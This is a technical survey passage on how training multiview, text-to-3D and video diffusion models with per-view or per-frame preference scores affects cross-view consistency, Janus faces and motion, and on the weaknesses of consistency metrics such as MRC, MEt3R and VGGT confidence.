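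The starting noise matters as well. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, show that the usual step-by-step penalty does not lead to $q_\lambda$. Training changes the denoising steps but leaves the distribution of starting noise alone, so the best it can do is to apply the exponential factor separately for each starting noise $x_T$:

$$q(x\mid x_T)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid x_T)\,e^{\lambda S(x)}$$

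The relevant covariance is then the covariance among sets that start from the same noise, averaged over all noises. Suppose that in the two-view example half the starting noises never lead to a two-faced pair, while the other half do so 10% of the time. At $\lambda=3$ the two-faced share is then 35% instead of 51%, and it can't exceed 50% at any $\lambda$. If the noise fully determined the outcome, the share would stay at 5%. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove the discrepancy with a noise schedule that makes the finished image independent of the starting noise during fine-tuning. This brings the trained model closer to the intended optimum, which helps only if the reward is good.

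Other features of real training push $\lambda$ up. Some methods measure each round's change against the model from the previous round. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) explains that repeatedly updating the reference model can make the exponential factors accumulate. Five rounds at $\lambda=1$ amount to $\lambda=5$, which would raise the two-faced share from 5% to 89%. The same could have happened over the 70 rounds that Zhang and colleagues ran without a penalty tied to the base model. GRPO can have a related effect because it divides by the spread of scores, which magnifies small differences in raw score when the images in a group score almost alike.

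A reported KL divergence does not show how much consistency a model has lost. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warns against using it to compare different optimisation methods, because a small but well-targeted change can alter a model's behaviour substantially. In the two-view example, a model that made only two-faced pairs would have a divergence of just $\log 20$, or about 3, from a base model that got 95% of pairs right.

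Training also reinforces only the outputs it samples. If the model draws eight pairs for a prompt and 5% of pairs have two faces, there is a 66% chance that none of the eight will have two. Very rare failures may never appear in a short run, however well they would have scored. However, while an ideal optimiser could adjust the probability of each set separately, a network's weights affect many sets at once, so rewarding faces in front views may make them more likely in back views too.

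There is a version of the covariance rule that holds for a real network. If training moves the weights a small distance $\varepsilon$ in some direction $g$, expected consistency changes by approximately

$$\varepsilon\;\nabla_\theta\mathbb E[C]\cdot g$$

Consistency falls if $g$ points away from the direction that improves it. When $g$ is the gradient of the summed score, this condition replaces negative covariance as the test for harm, and the two can disagree. A negative covariance in the base model's outputs is therefore a reason to expect harm from real training but doesn't prove it, and training can still do harm when the covariance is zero.

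### Credit for the other views' scores

The direction $g$ may not even be the gradient of the summed score. The half-finished views share attention, so an early step that starts to draw a face in the back view can also change the front view and its score, and a correct update has to include that effect.

Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, prove the general rule. To find the gradient of a total cost or reward, one weights each random step by the sum of all the costs or rewards that it can influence. For the summed per-view score, the policy gradient is therefore

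$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\sum_v\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x^v_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;\sum_u R(x_0^u,c)\Big]$$

where $x_t$ contains all the noisy views at step $t$. A simpler method weights each view's steps by that view's own score:

$$g=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\sum_v\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x^v_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;R(x_0^v,c)\Big]$$

The two would be equal if no view's steps affected any other view's score, because the omitted products would average to zero. This is true at the last denoising step, since the views have no later step in which to interact, but it generally isn't true at earlier steps.

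In the blurred example with $b=0.6$, drawing a face in the back view raises that view's score from 0 to 0.4 but lowers the front view's from 1 to 0.4. The sum falls from 1 to 0.8, so the correct gradient makes two-faced pairs rarer. The simpler method credits the back view's steps only with the back view's score. It counts the gain of 0.4 but leaves out the loss of 0.6, so it makes two-faced pairs more common despite the blur. At $\lambda=5$ their share would be 28% instead of 1.9%, and the mean score per view, which training is supposed to maximise, would fall from 0.495 to 0.472.

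Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, describe the same problem among separate learning agents. When each agent learns from its own reward, the update ignores how its actions affect the other agents' rewards. They explain that learning from individual rewards is still often faster, because a summed reward includes random variation from every other agent, which makes the gradient noisier as the number of agents grows. Their method counts another agent's rewards only from the moment when an action can begin to affect them. This removes much of the noise when agents rarely interact, but much less in a multiview model, where attention can carry an influence to other views at the next denoising step.

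Zhang and colleagues' per-view loss has this second form. At the start of a round, when the new and old weights are equal, its gradient weights each view's steps by the gap in that view's own score. When they train on HyperScore alone, all six views receive the same score, so no credit is lost. They attribute the loss of consistency to methods that treat each view independently and provide "no explicit cross-view supervision". That explanation combines two separate faults. The reward contains no term for agreement between views, and the update ignores effects between views. None of the runs in their tables separates the two. A direct test would train twice on PickScore, once with each view's own score as the weight and once with the sum of all six.

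Backpropagation through the entire denoising process, by contrast, automatically includes the views' effects on one another, because the derivatives pass through the shared attention. The ideal solution also includes them. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that each ideal denoising step multiplies the starting model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward expected from the resulting state. For a multiview model, that state includes every noisy view, and the expected reward includes every view's score.

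The timing of credit also matters. Kang and colleagues give less credit to early denoising steps, arguing that these have little influence on the finished image. In a multiview model, this would presumably weaken the score's effect on the layout, including the number of faces. It would presumably also weaken the omitted effects between views, which need several remaining steps to develop.

Giving every view's steps the summed score would correct the second fault but not the first, and it would make the gradient noisier. In the original example, where a mismatch causes no blur, the back view's extra face doesn't change the front view's score, so both updates reinforce it equally and the ideal two-faced share at $\lambda=5$ is still 89%.

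## How is agreement between views measured, and what do the measures miss?

The usual test of agreement is to build a 3D model from the generated views and check how well it reproduces them. This catches many mismatches, but a fox with two faces can still be a coherent 3D shape, so views of it can pass. Checking for repeated faces catches that fault but misses a collar that changes color between views. Training on a reconstruction test can also raise the score without improving agreement.

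### The reconstruction test

An early version comes from Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Carve3D*, who called it multi-view reconstruction consistency (MRC). Their multiview model draws four views of an object. A second network, the Large Reconstruction Model, takes these views and their camera positions and builds a neural radiance field (NeRF), which assigns a color and a density to every point in space. A renderer then produces pictures of the NeRF from the same four cameras, and the measure compares them with the originals:

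$$\text{MRC}(x)=\frac14\sum_{v=1}^{4} d(x^v,\hat x^v)$$

Here $\hat x^v$ is the rendering that corresponds to view $x^v$, and $d$ is LPIPS, a distance that compares the features a neural network extracts from two pictures instead of comparing their pixels. Lower values mean better agreement. If the front view shows a fox with a raised paw and the side view shows that paw on the ground, no single shape can match both, so at least one rendering will differ from its view.

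An older form of the test trains a NeRF from scratch on some of the views and compares its renderings with the rest. Asim, Wewer and colleagues (2025), in *MEt3R*, object that this takes many images and a lot of computation, and that a bad result may come from poor NeRF training rather than from the views. The Large Reconstruction Model needs only four to six images and a single pass. But MRC uses the same images to build the 3D model and to test it, so a flexible enough 3D model could reproduce four unrelated images, one from each direction. This is presumably harder with the Large Reconstruction Model because it learned from ordinary objects.

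To test MRC, Xie and colleagues rendered four views of a 3D lion, which agree because they show the same model, and used Photoshop's generative fill to redraw part of the fourth. As the redrawn patch grew to 50 by 50 pixels and then to 110 by 110, the lion's right paw no longer matched the other views, the paw in the NeRF came out broken, and MRC rose steadily. MRC also rose when they turned the object slightly in one view but gave the network the original camera position. MRC therefore responds when only one of four views is altered, but none of these tests involved a second face.

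They then trained Instant3D, an existing text-to-multiview model, with the negative of MRC as the reward. On about 415 prompts from DreamFusion, an early text-to-3D system, average MRC fell by about a third, from 0.0892 for the base model to 0.0606 for the trained one. Reward training used only 30 prompts, none from the test set. Ten times as much ordinary training on renderings of 3D objects lowered MRC to 0.0685, but the pictures lost realism, variety and fine texture.

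A model should do well on a measure it was trained on, so the user study is more persuasive. Fifteen participants compared the base and trained models on 20 new prompts, with the same starting noise for both. They judged the trained model more consistent 68% of the time and split evenly on which model followed the prompt better. They saw the four views and a video of the reconstructed NeRF rotating, so their judgements partly depended on the same reconstruction network as MRC, but they show that people could see the improvement.

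### Gaming the test

A model can lower its MRC by drawing smaller objects. These generators put the object on a white background, which the NeRF reproduces almost perfectly. If all the mismatch is on the object, halving its width and height cuts the average mismatch over the whole picture to roughly a quarter. Xie and colleagues found that objects shrank substantially during training when the distance was measured over the whole picture, and they expected longer training to end in blank white images. They prevented this by cropping each view and its rendering to the smallest square around the object in the view, then enlarging the crops to a fixed size. The objects then stayed about as large as the base model's.

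Even with cropping, prolonged training on MRC made the pictures lose texture and variety and follow their prompts less well. Part of the reason is that the Large Reconstruction Model loses fine detail, so even true views of a real 3D object score above zero. A fox with sharply drawn fur will never match its slightly smoothed rendering, and the model being trained can reduce the distance by drawing less fur. Some of the drop from 0.0892 to 0.0606 may therefore reflect lost detail instead of better agreement.

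MRC doesn't measure whether the pictures are rich, varied or true to the prompt, which is the opposite weakness to that of a per-view score. If the sets that reconstruct best also tend to be the plainest, the covariance rule implies that ideal training on MRC makes pictures plainer. Narnhofer and colleagues got blurry images when they used their matching reward alone, which fits this pattern.

Xie and colleagues noticed that image quality tended to drop when the model diverged far from the base model. In one run, the divergence was much higher at round 30 than at rounds 15 and 45, and the pug drawn at round 30 was missing its body. They added a KL penalty, which slowed the divergence without slowing the improvement in MRC. They also stopped training early, when the divergence reached a fixed limit they had chosen by looking at the pictures.

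Other geometric rewards have similar loopholes. *Edit in 2D, Verify in 3D* trained an image editor partly on rewards from the reconstruction network VGGT, and also tried two older measures in their place. Structure from motion matches distinctive points between pictures, estimates where the cameras and points were, and checks how well the points project back into each picture. Reprojection error moves the pixels of one view to where they should appear in the next and compares the colors. The quality rating below is GPT-4.1's judgement of how well the edits followed the instruction and how good they looked.

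| Consistency reward | Quality rating (higher is better) | Reprojection error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 5.26 | 0.077 |
| VGGT, without the anchor image | 4.34 | 0.091 |
| Structure from motion | 0.97 | 0.201 |
| Reprojection error | 1.41 | 0.065 |

With structure from motion as the reward, the editor soon produced pictures with almost no texture. Such pictures contain few distinctive points, so few points could be projected back to the wrong place. The reward based on reprojection error produced the lowest reprojection error of any run, but some of the worst pictures. It led to severe blur, because blurred pictures differ less in color even when the shapes in them disagree.

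VGGT worked better, but the editor was also rewarded for matching an anchor image, a good edit of one view made separately. Without the anchor image, the results became too smooth. All these runs used only scenes of faces, so they show that the loopholes exist but not how common they would be elsewhere.

### Measures built on reconstruction networks

Since 2025, several measures have replaced the full NeRF with networks that estimate 3D points directly from pictures. MEt3R, proposed by Asim and colleagues, gives two views to a network called DUSt3R, which predicts a 3D point for every pixel without knowing the camera positions. MEt3R then uses those points to project image features from one view into the other. The score is one minus the average similarity of the features where the views overlap. It ranges from 0 to 2, and lower scores mean better agreement.

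Comparing features instead of colors removes some of the advantage of blur. When Asim and colleagues compared colors, a generator with blurry output scored better than real video, but when they compared features, real video scored best. Features are also less sensitive to lighting, which is useful because a shiny object looks different from each side, but the comparison may then miss a collar that changes color. MEt3R ignores anything visible in only one view, and it excludes picture quality by design, so that needs a separate measure.

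VGGT processes all the views together and gives a confidence for each pixel's estimated depth. *Edit in 2D, Verify in 3D* uses the average confidence as a measure of consistency. The network learned this confidence by minimising, for a pixel with error $e$ and confidence $c$, roughly

$$c\,e-\alpha\log c$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed weight. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives $c=\alpha/e$, so high confidence means that VGGT expects a small error in its depth. Views that contradict each other usually make depth harder to estimate. In tests on 100 sets of nine views, average confidence fell almost linearly as the researchers replaced more of the views with separately edited versions. The drop was also local: adding glasses in one view lowered confidence around the eyes.

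But *SyncLight* (2026), which changes the lighting in several views at once, notes that VGGT's confidence in its matches also falls when two cameras are far apart or see little of the same surface, however good the result. Its measure corrects for this by counting VGGT's matches between two output views as a percentage of those between the true views. This requires true views, which exist for relighting but not for a fox generated from a prompt.

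Networks like these can also find geometry where there is none. Paul, Kaushik and Yuille (2026), in *Can These Views Be One Scene?*, tested them on sets of 3 to 21 pictures that mixed photographs from different scenes or contained random noise. They ran MEt3R with MASt3R, a later relative of DUSt3R, and it gave these spoiled sets worse average scores than true sets in only 8 of 35 comparisons. It even rated random mixtures of nine scenes as more consistent than photographs of a single scene.

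The main cause was the reconstruction network. In the random mixtures, about 89% of the pairs came from different scenes and should have had no overlap, but DUSt3R reported no overlap for only 26%. Replacing the simple average of the mismatches with a statistic that gives more weight to their spread raised the result to 25 of 35. Pure noise still scored better than real photographs at every set size. Multiview models seldom produce anything this bad, so the tests provide little evidence about ordinary errors. They matter more if a generator trains on such a measure, since training could move it towards images that the network wrongly reconstructs as a scene.

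Paul and colleagues therefore returned to classical geometry. The program COLMAP matches distinctive points between pictures and discards matches that don't fit any consistent set of camera positions. If too few matches remain, COLMAP fails, and their measure penalizes the pictures. The measure multiplies three quantities: the share of pixels with a reliable depth, how closely two estimates of that depth agree, and how much of the circle around the scene the recovered cameras cover. Textureless pictures should score poorly because few of their pixels would get a reliable depth, but the paper does not test this by training a generator on the measure.

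On 24 scenes with nine input photographs each, this measure ranked eight generators almost exactly as people did (rank correlation 0.98, versus 0.24 for MEt3R). The comparison is less decisive than it looks because votes on realism and plausibility made up half of the human ranking, and the share of the circle covered had a correlation of 0.93 by itself. The generators also made 50-frame videos that circled the scene, so neighboring frames were about 7 degrees apart. Six evenly spaced views of a fox are 60 degrees apart and share much less surface, so COLMAP could easily fail on them even if they agreed perfectly. It can also fail on smooth or shiny objects.

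### When the views agree on an impossible animal

Views can agree perfectly and still show an implausible object. If a sculptor made a fox's head with a face on each side, photographs of the front and back would agree because they show one real object. A reconstruction test would have no reason to reject them, though it might do so anyway if its network handles such unusual heads badly. *Eval3D* (Duggal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows a generated corgi of this kind, which looks reasonable from the front and from the back but has more than one face.

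Whether a geometric test detects an extra face depends on where the face is. Views from opposite sides share almost no surface, so they can each show a face without contradicting each other. Two cameras 60 degrees apart should both see the same cheek, but at different angles. If both show the fox from straight ahead, a solid head could match them only if it had two faces, and each picture would then also show part of the other face. If neither does, the views disagree. The fox with three frontal faces among six views could therefore have extra faces that are geometrically consistent, views that contradict each other, or both.

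Measures based on reconstruction networks may favor repeated faces. Paul and colleagues found that all four networks they examined, including VGGT and DUSt3R, gave high confidence scores when every picture in a set was identical. Two nearly identical frontal views look like two photographs taken from nearly the same place. The percentage in *SyncLight* could exceed 100 for such a pair, since the copies would match almost everywhere. *Edit in 2D, Verify in 3D* includes a partial safeguard, a second reward that compares the camera movement VGGT infers between neighboring views with the intended movement. A repeated front should look as if the camera had hardly moved, which would lower this reward.

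Duggal and colleagues test plausibility more directly. They give one view to Stable-Zero123, a model that predicts how an object looks from other sides, and compare its predictions with the actual views at 90-degree steps. Given a fox's face, the model should predict the back of a head on the opposite side, so a second face there lowers the score. But the model makes mistakes, and the test agreed with people's judgements only 69.2% of the time. On the same question, the per-image score ImageReward agreed with them 63.7% of the time.

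A system can do well on one kind of consistency and badly on another. Duggal and colleagues also measured whether an object's shape fits what its surface appears to show, and whether each point on the surface keeps similar image features from view to view. Among six text-to-3D systems, Magic3D ranked first for the fit between shape and appearance, at 94.1%, but fifth for stable features, at 61.5%. A system based on Gaussian splatting, which builds objects from many small blurred blobs, ranked last for fit and first for stable features. Duggal and colleagues suggest that Magic3D does well on fit because it makes simple, rounded shapes. *MVGBench* (2025) also measures geometry separately, using a 3D measure for it and a vision-language model for image quality and whether the content makes sense.

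The simplest way to find repeated faces is for people to look at the results and count them, as several text-to-3D studies do. *RecDreamer* (2025) automates this with a classifier that estimates whether a picture shows an object's front, back or side. It averages the classifier's probabilities over all views and computes the entropy of the average,

$$H=-\sum_k \bar p_k\log\bar p_k,\qquad \bar p_k=\frac1V\sum_{v=1}^{V}p(k\mid x^v)$$

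where $k$ runs over the possible poses. Four correct views of a fox, one each from the front, back, left and right, give an entropy of $\log 4$, about 1.39. If the back view shows another front, the entropy falls to 1.04. But four different foxes in the right poses would also score 1.39, and so would the correct fox with its front and back views swapped.

Even per-view scores can help if they are compared across camera angles. *Debiasing Diffusion Priors via 3D Attention for Consistent Gaussian Splatting* recommends this over averaging CLIP's scores, because the match with the prompt should weaken as the camera moves towards the back of the object. This method can't help with a vase that looks the same from every side. *CaPa* (2025) compares pictures of an object's bare shape with pictures of its painted surface, on the assumption that a face painted on the back of a head won't fit the shape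 beneath. The comparison would miss a second face that appears in both the shape and the paint.

Testing Zhang and colleagues' claim that per-view training harms geometric consistency therefore requires two separate measurements. Counting extra faces among the animals would show whether they became less plausible, and a reconstruction test such as MRC on the same sets would show whether their views disagreed more. HyperScore's overall grade can't separate these two faults. However, if training on PickScore adds fine texture that the reconstruction network can't reproduce, MRC will get worse even when the views agree as well as before. One way to check would be to blur the trained model's pictures until they are no more detailed than the base model's, then recompute MRC.

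## Do per-image scores also damage 3D objects?

Adding a preference score to text-to-3D generation made objects with two faces slightly rarer in the only published count that allows a comparison. These objects are common even without a preference score, because the image models used to make them are biased towards front views. Some pictures show an object's shape distorted by aggressive or prolonged training with a score, but nobody has published how often this happens.

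### How score distillation works

DreamFusion, a system from 2022, adjusts a single 3D object until pictures of it satisfy an image model. Its method, *score distillation*, became the basis of many text-to-3D systems. (The "score" in the name is a statistical term for the direction in which a picture becomes more probable, and has nothing to do with preferences.)

The object is usually a NeRF with adjustable parameters $\theta$. At each step, the system picks a random camera position $v$, renders a picture $x_0=g(\theta,v)$ and adds random noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t$. An image model, whose own weights stay fixed, predicts the noise from $x_t$ and the prompt $c$. The error in this prediction then passes back through the renderer and changes the object:

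$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb E_{t,\epsilon,v}\Big[\omega(t)\,\big(\epsilon_\phi(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\big)\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}\Big]$$

Here $\epsilon_\phi$ is the predicted noise and $\omega(t)$ is a weight that depends on the noise level. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (not the Zhang and colleagues who trained the multiview model) give an equivalent form that is easier to picture in *Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation* (2026). In this form, the image model turns the noisy rendering into a clean picture, and the update pulls the original rendering towards that picture. If the back of a fox's head is still blurry and the clean picture contains a muzzle, the back of the head starts to grow a muzzle.

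All the renderings show the same 3D object, so they are consistent with each other by construction. The failure is therefore an implausible object, such as a fox with a face on both sides of its head, and such an object can pass a reconstruction test.

The image model judges each rendering without seeing the others, so it already works much like a per-view score. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Nabla-R2D3*, make the connection explicit. They define a reward for a 3D object $z$ by averaging an image reward over camera positions,

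$$\log R_{\text{3D}}(z)=\mathbb E_{v}\big[\log R(g(z,v))\big]$$

and point out that if $\log R$ is the negative of an image model's denoising error, this is essentially the objective of score distillation. The Janus problem in text-to-3D is thus itself a result of optimising views one at a time. A preference score adds a second judge with the same limitation, and the practical question is whether this second judge makes matters worse.

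### The bias towards front views

Zhang, Tong and colleagues attribute the extra faces to the image model's training pictures. They took 10,000 random images from LAION-2B, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, and used a CLIP-based classifier to label them as front, side or back views, dropping the uncertain cases. Front views were clearly the most common. They call this a pilot study, and CLIP may be biased toward the label "front", since it was also trained on pictures from the internet.

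An earlier version of the paper, *Structural Energy-Guided Sampling for View-Consistent Text-to-3D* (2025), had already looked for the bias during generation. It also recorded and classified the clean pictures that the image model produced during score distillation. Most were front views, even though the camera positions were spread evenly around the object. The paper shows this distribution for a single prompt, a pug in a bee costume.

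Text-to-3D systems often try to prevent this by adding words such as "back view" to the prompt when the camera is behind the object. But *RecDreamer* found that image models still produced too many front views when the prompt asked for another direction. It therefore changes the target of score distillation by reweighting the image model's distribution:

$$\tilde p(x)=p(x)\sum_k\frac{f(k)}{p(k)}\,p(k\mid x)$$

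where $p(k)$ is the share of pictures in pose $k$ and $f(k)$ is the desired share. If 80% of the pictures showed the front and the target was 25%, a clearly frontal picture would get a weight of about 0.31. If only 5% showed the back, a clear back view would get a weight of 5.

On 22 prompts, this raised the entropy of the poses to 1.25, from 1.07 for the method that *RecDreamer* builds on. Part of that gain may come from using the same pose classifier for generation and testing. With a separate classifier based on CLIP, entropy rose only from 1.028 to 1.038. The printed examples also have fewer repeated faces, and no preference score was involved, so they support the view that the image model's bias is a cause.

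With the reweighting, the average CLIP distance between the renderings and the prompt rose from 0.6807 to 0.6842. *RecDreamer* attributes this increase to correct side and back views. That explanation fits CLIP's tendency to favor repeated front views, but the increase is tiny.

### Janus rates without a preference score

Zhang, Tong and colleagues also tested a correction for the bias. For each prompt, Stable Diffusion generates 20 pictures of the object from behind, and CLIP selects the three that best match the words "back view". During score distillation, the method adjusts the image model's predictions so that their internal features, which encode layout, move closer to those of the selected pictures. A filter can also discard predictions that don't fit the requested view.

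They report a Janus rate, the percentage of objects with repeated or misplaced front features, for three existing systems. They used 124 prompts, rendered each object from four evenly spaced directions, and inspected the pictures themselves.

| System | Janus rate | With structural guidance |
|---|---|---|
| DreamFusion | 72.73% | 63.64% |
| Magic3D | 68.18% | 56.36% |
| LucidDreamer | 58.06% | 48.39% |

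None of these systems used a preference score, so the middle column shows how often the fault occurs without one. Any single reduction in the table could be due to chance, but the rate fell in all three comparisons. Around half or more of the objects still had the fault after the correction, so either the guidance removes only part of the bias or the bias isn't the whole cause.

The exact rates may not be reliable. Those for DreamFusion and Magic3D don't correspond to whole numbers of objects out of 124 but do out of 110, so some objects are presumably missing from those counts. The definition also changed between versions of the paper. In the 2025 version, missing structures were counted as well as duplicated ones, while the 2026 version describes only faults in front-facing features, yet the rates are identical.

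The choice of image model matters too. With the prompt "a DSLR photo of a corgi puppy" and five random seeds, DreamFusion produced five Janus objects using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three using version 2.1. Five seeds are too few to estimate a rate, but the results show that a system can fail often on an easy animal even without a preference score.

### Adding a reward based on views

Isolating the effect of a preference score requires running the same system with and without it. Zou, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in *DreamCS* while testing their own reward. They argue that rewards computed from 2D renderings can favor objects that look plausible from some directions but have structural flaws elsewhere, which leads to Janus faces and incomplete shapes. Their alternative, RewardCS, was trained on more than 30,000 meshes graded by a language model and then checked by people. Its input is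 the area, angles and orientation of the mesh's triangles, without colors, so it can't detect a second face that is only painted on.

One of the rewards they compared it with is Reward3D, from a system called DreamReward. Reward3D adapts the per-image score ImageReward using people's judgements of rendered 3D objects. Leng, Tu and colleagues (2026) note in *Preference Score Distillation* that it requires four views as input. It is therefore not strictly a per-image score, and it could have learned to penalize some repeated fronts.

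DreamDPO, another method in the comparison, is closer to a test of per-image scores. As Leng and colleagues describe it, DreamDPO adds two different noises to the same rendering and uses an existing 2D reward to create a winner and a loser. The method then moves the object towards the image model's prediction for the winner and away from its prediction for the loser.

Zou and colleagues had 60 participants look for Janus artifacts in objects made from 60 prompts in GPTEval3D, a text-to-3D benchmark. In the table, MVDream refers to score distillation from the multiview model of that name.

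| Reward added | MVDream: Janus share | DreamFusion: Janus share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 61% |
| Reward3D | 44% | 53% |
| DreamDPO | 43% | 50% |
| RewardCS | 30% | 41% |
| Reward3D and RewardCS | 28% | 39% |

Reward3D lowered the Janus share by eight percentage points from the unrewarded baseline in both systems, and DreamDPO lowered it by nine and eleven points. RewardCS lowered it by 22 and 20 points. The results support the claim that a reward that uses the mesh works better, but they contradict the suggestion in the paper's abstract that view-based rewards lead to the Janus problem. Zou and colleagues also credit Reward3D with improving consistency across views when they combine it with RewardCS.

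Eight percentage points is only about five of the 60 objects, so the benefit of Reward3D could be due to chance. But a large harmful effect is unlikely, because the share fell in both systems and with both view-based methods.

Other measures mostly give the same result. In a separate user study, 3D plausibility ratings rose from 2.87 for plain MVDream to 3.15 with Reward3D and 3.72 with RewardCS. With Reward3D, an automatic geometry grade rose from 2.53 to 2.77 in DreamFusion and from 2.79 to 2.87 in MVDream, but fell from 2.65 to 2.55 in the second stage of Magic3D. That grade comes from a separately trained version of RewardCS, so it is probably biased toward RewardCS, but there is no obvious reason to expect a bias toward Reward3D.

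View-based rewards may do less harm to 3D objects than to a multiview model's outputs because all the views show the same object. Adding a second face to the back of a fox's head also changes the cheeks and ears, which can make the side views look worse. The updates therefore account for those views too, unlike updates from Zhang and colleagues' loss for separate views. The covariance condition for harm requires two-faced objects to still score higher on average, and whether they do depends on how much worse the side views look.

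### Using HPSv2 during score distillation

Leng and colleagues obtained better 3D objects with HPSv2.1, an ordinary per-image score and a later version of HPSv2. They argue that a score trained on clean pictures gives misleading pixel-by-pixel directions when the image model works with noisy ones. Their method therefore adds two different noises to each rendering, has the image model turn both results into clean pictures, and uses HPSv2.1 to choose the better one. It then adjusts the object in the direction that makes the chosen picture more likely. HPSv2.1 is also used to adjust the negative prompt, an input that steers the image model away from unwanted features.

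With MVDream as the image model, the method raised PickScore from 20.55 to 20.99 on 200 prompts, although it did not use PickScore as a reward. In a small user study that asked about structure and appearance, participants preferred its results to those of plain MVDream, DreamReward and DreamDPO.

The geometry figures are harder to interpret because Leng and colleagues don't report them for MVDream without a reward. Their method beat DreamReward on all three measures they used from *Eval3D*. It scored 81.0% against 70.4% on the fit between an object's shape and its apparent surface, but only 84.7% against 82.8% on the measure that predicts an object's unseen sides, which is the most relevant to extra faces. The comparison shows that their way of applying a reward produces better geometry on these measures than DreamReward's, but not whether either improves on the baseline.

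They also found over-optimisation in their own method. On 40 difficult prompts, adjusting the negative prompt four times as fast raised HPSv2.1, the target score, from 0.23 to 0.24, but lowered PickScore from 19.99 to 19.85 and ImageReward from −0.25 to −0.49. All three scores were still above the MVDream baseline, so the faster setting lost only part of the method's gain on PickScore and ImageReward.

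Leng and colleagues report that the Janus problem persists when they use Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the image model. That model already produced three Janus corgis out of five without any preference score. The result therefore shows that HPSv2.1 doesn't remove the bias, but it isn't evidence that it adds to it.

### Training a 3D generator on per-image scores

The objects in *Nabla-R2D3* come from generators trained on 3D data, which produce a finished object in about eight seconds. These generators are less likely than an image model to repeat an object's front on its other sides, so any extra faces that appear after reward training are more likely to be a result of that training. Liu and colleagues rendered each object from about four directions, averaged a per-image reward over the pictures and used the average to update the generator's weights.

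They compared several training methods, including the backpropagation method DRaFT. Their own method also uses the reward's gradient, but it aims for the same kind of reweighted base model as training with a KL penalty. In the one comparison they show with the same random seeds, the generator trained with DRaFT produced an object with a severe Janus problem and theirs did not. They don't report how often the problem occurred.

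DRaFT also drifted further from the base model than the paper's method did. With HPSv2 as the reward, DRaFT raised the score from 22.86 to 32.65, while the paper's method raised it to 27.85. FID, which the paper uses to measure this drift, rose from 55 to 225 with DRaFT and to 131 with the paper's method. DRaFT's greater drift could therefore be due to its higher score. But with a different reward, one for aesthetic quality, DRaFT reached a lower score than the paper's method (5.51 against 6.44) and still had a higher FID (338 against 218). So the damage depends on the training method as well as the reward.

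Liu and colleagues also used their method to train MVDream on the aesthetic reward, then turned its views into 3D objects with a reconstruction network. These objects had visible artifacts, unlike those from a 3D generator trained on the same reward. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that a 3D representation helps preserve consistency. But they don't show MVDream's results before reward training, and the reconstruction network may have introduced some of the artifacts.

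Their own method also fails if training goes on too long. They show generated animals before and after excessive training with either the aesthetic reward or HPSv2, and the feet become unnatural with both. These pictures are the most direct evidence that a per-image score can damage a 3D object's shape, because they include the base model's version for comparison.

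## What do per-frame scores do to video?

In the clearest experiment so far, training a video generator on a per-frame score improved the individual frames but removed most of the motion. In earlier work with an image score, shapes twitched and colors jittered from one frame to the next instead. Scores for whole clips and rewards for agreement between frames can also suppress motion, so a reward that takes several frames as input doesn't necessarily preserve it.

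### What a per-frame score misses

Suppose a video of a running fox has frames $x^1,\dots,x^F$ and its reward is the average of their per-frame scores:

$$R(x)=\frac1F\sum_{i=1}^{F} r(x^i,c)$$

Shuffling the frames leaves this reward unchanged, although the fox would then jump back and forth across the screen. Repeating any video's best frame $F$ times gives a frozen video that scores at least as high as the original, because an average can't exceed its largest term. If the fox's running blurs some frames and lowers their scores, the frozen video scores strictly higher.

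Training can thus produce broken motion, in which successive frames are too inconsistent and objects flicker, twitch or change shape. It can also produce the opposite problem, near-still video, in which the frames are too similar and the fox hardly runs. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, warns that imperfect rewards can encourage either exaggerated motion or over-smoothed dynamics. Under the covariance condition, the outcome depends on which of the model's own videos score highest.

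A single measure can miss one of these failures. The benchmark VBench measures flicker by the average difference between frames, so a frozen video gets a perfect result. Its Dynamic Degree measure uses optical flow (an estimate of how far each pixel moves between frames) to find the percentage of videos with large motion. A video of a running fox can count toward that percentage even if the fox's legs melt.

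### Scoring fewer frames

In *InstructVideo*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained an early text-to-video model, ModelScopeT2V, on the image preference score HPSv2. They had no suitable score for whole videos, so they scored individual frames, reasoning that preferences about images should carry over. Their prompts described the same 45 animals that Zhang and colleagues later used for multiview training. When they scored the frames densely, motion became less continuous.

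They made two changes. They divided each 16-frame video into four segments and scored one random frame from each. A plain average of those four scores still produced twitching shapes and jittering colors, so they also gave less weight to frames far from the middle:

$$R=\frac1S\sum_{i=1}^{S} f_i\,r(x^{g(i)},c),\qquad f_i=e^{-\lambda\,|g(i)-F/2|}$$

Here $S=4$ is the number of segments, $g(i)$ is the index of the frame drawn from segment $i$, and $\lambda=1$ sets how quickly the weight falls.

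Scoring four randomly drawn frames instead of all 16 doesn't change which videos have the highest expected reward. Each frame is equally likely to be drawn, so the expected average score is the same, and a frozen video remains optimal. Any benefit of sampling must come from how training proceeds, for instance from noisier updates.

The weights fall steeply away from the middle of the clip. With frames numbered from 0 to 15, frame 8 has a weight of 1, frame 7 has 0.37, frame 4 has 0.02 and frame 0 has 0.0003. The formula therefore mostly weakens the reward, to about 14% of what a plain average would give, and concentrates it in the middle eight frames, which receive about 98% of the expected weight.

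The evidence for the two changes is thin. Yuan and colleagues show one video, of a white dog walking in a park, and report that motion gets noticeably worse if either change is removed, but they don't measure motion. They also compared three values of $\lambda$ by plotting HPSv2 during training. At $\lambda=0.5$, which weights the frames more evenly, the score dropped steeply, then rose again with growing variance, which they took as a sign of declining quality.

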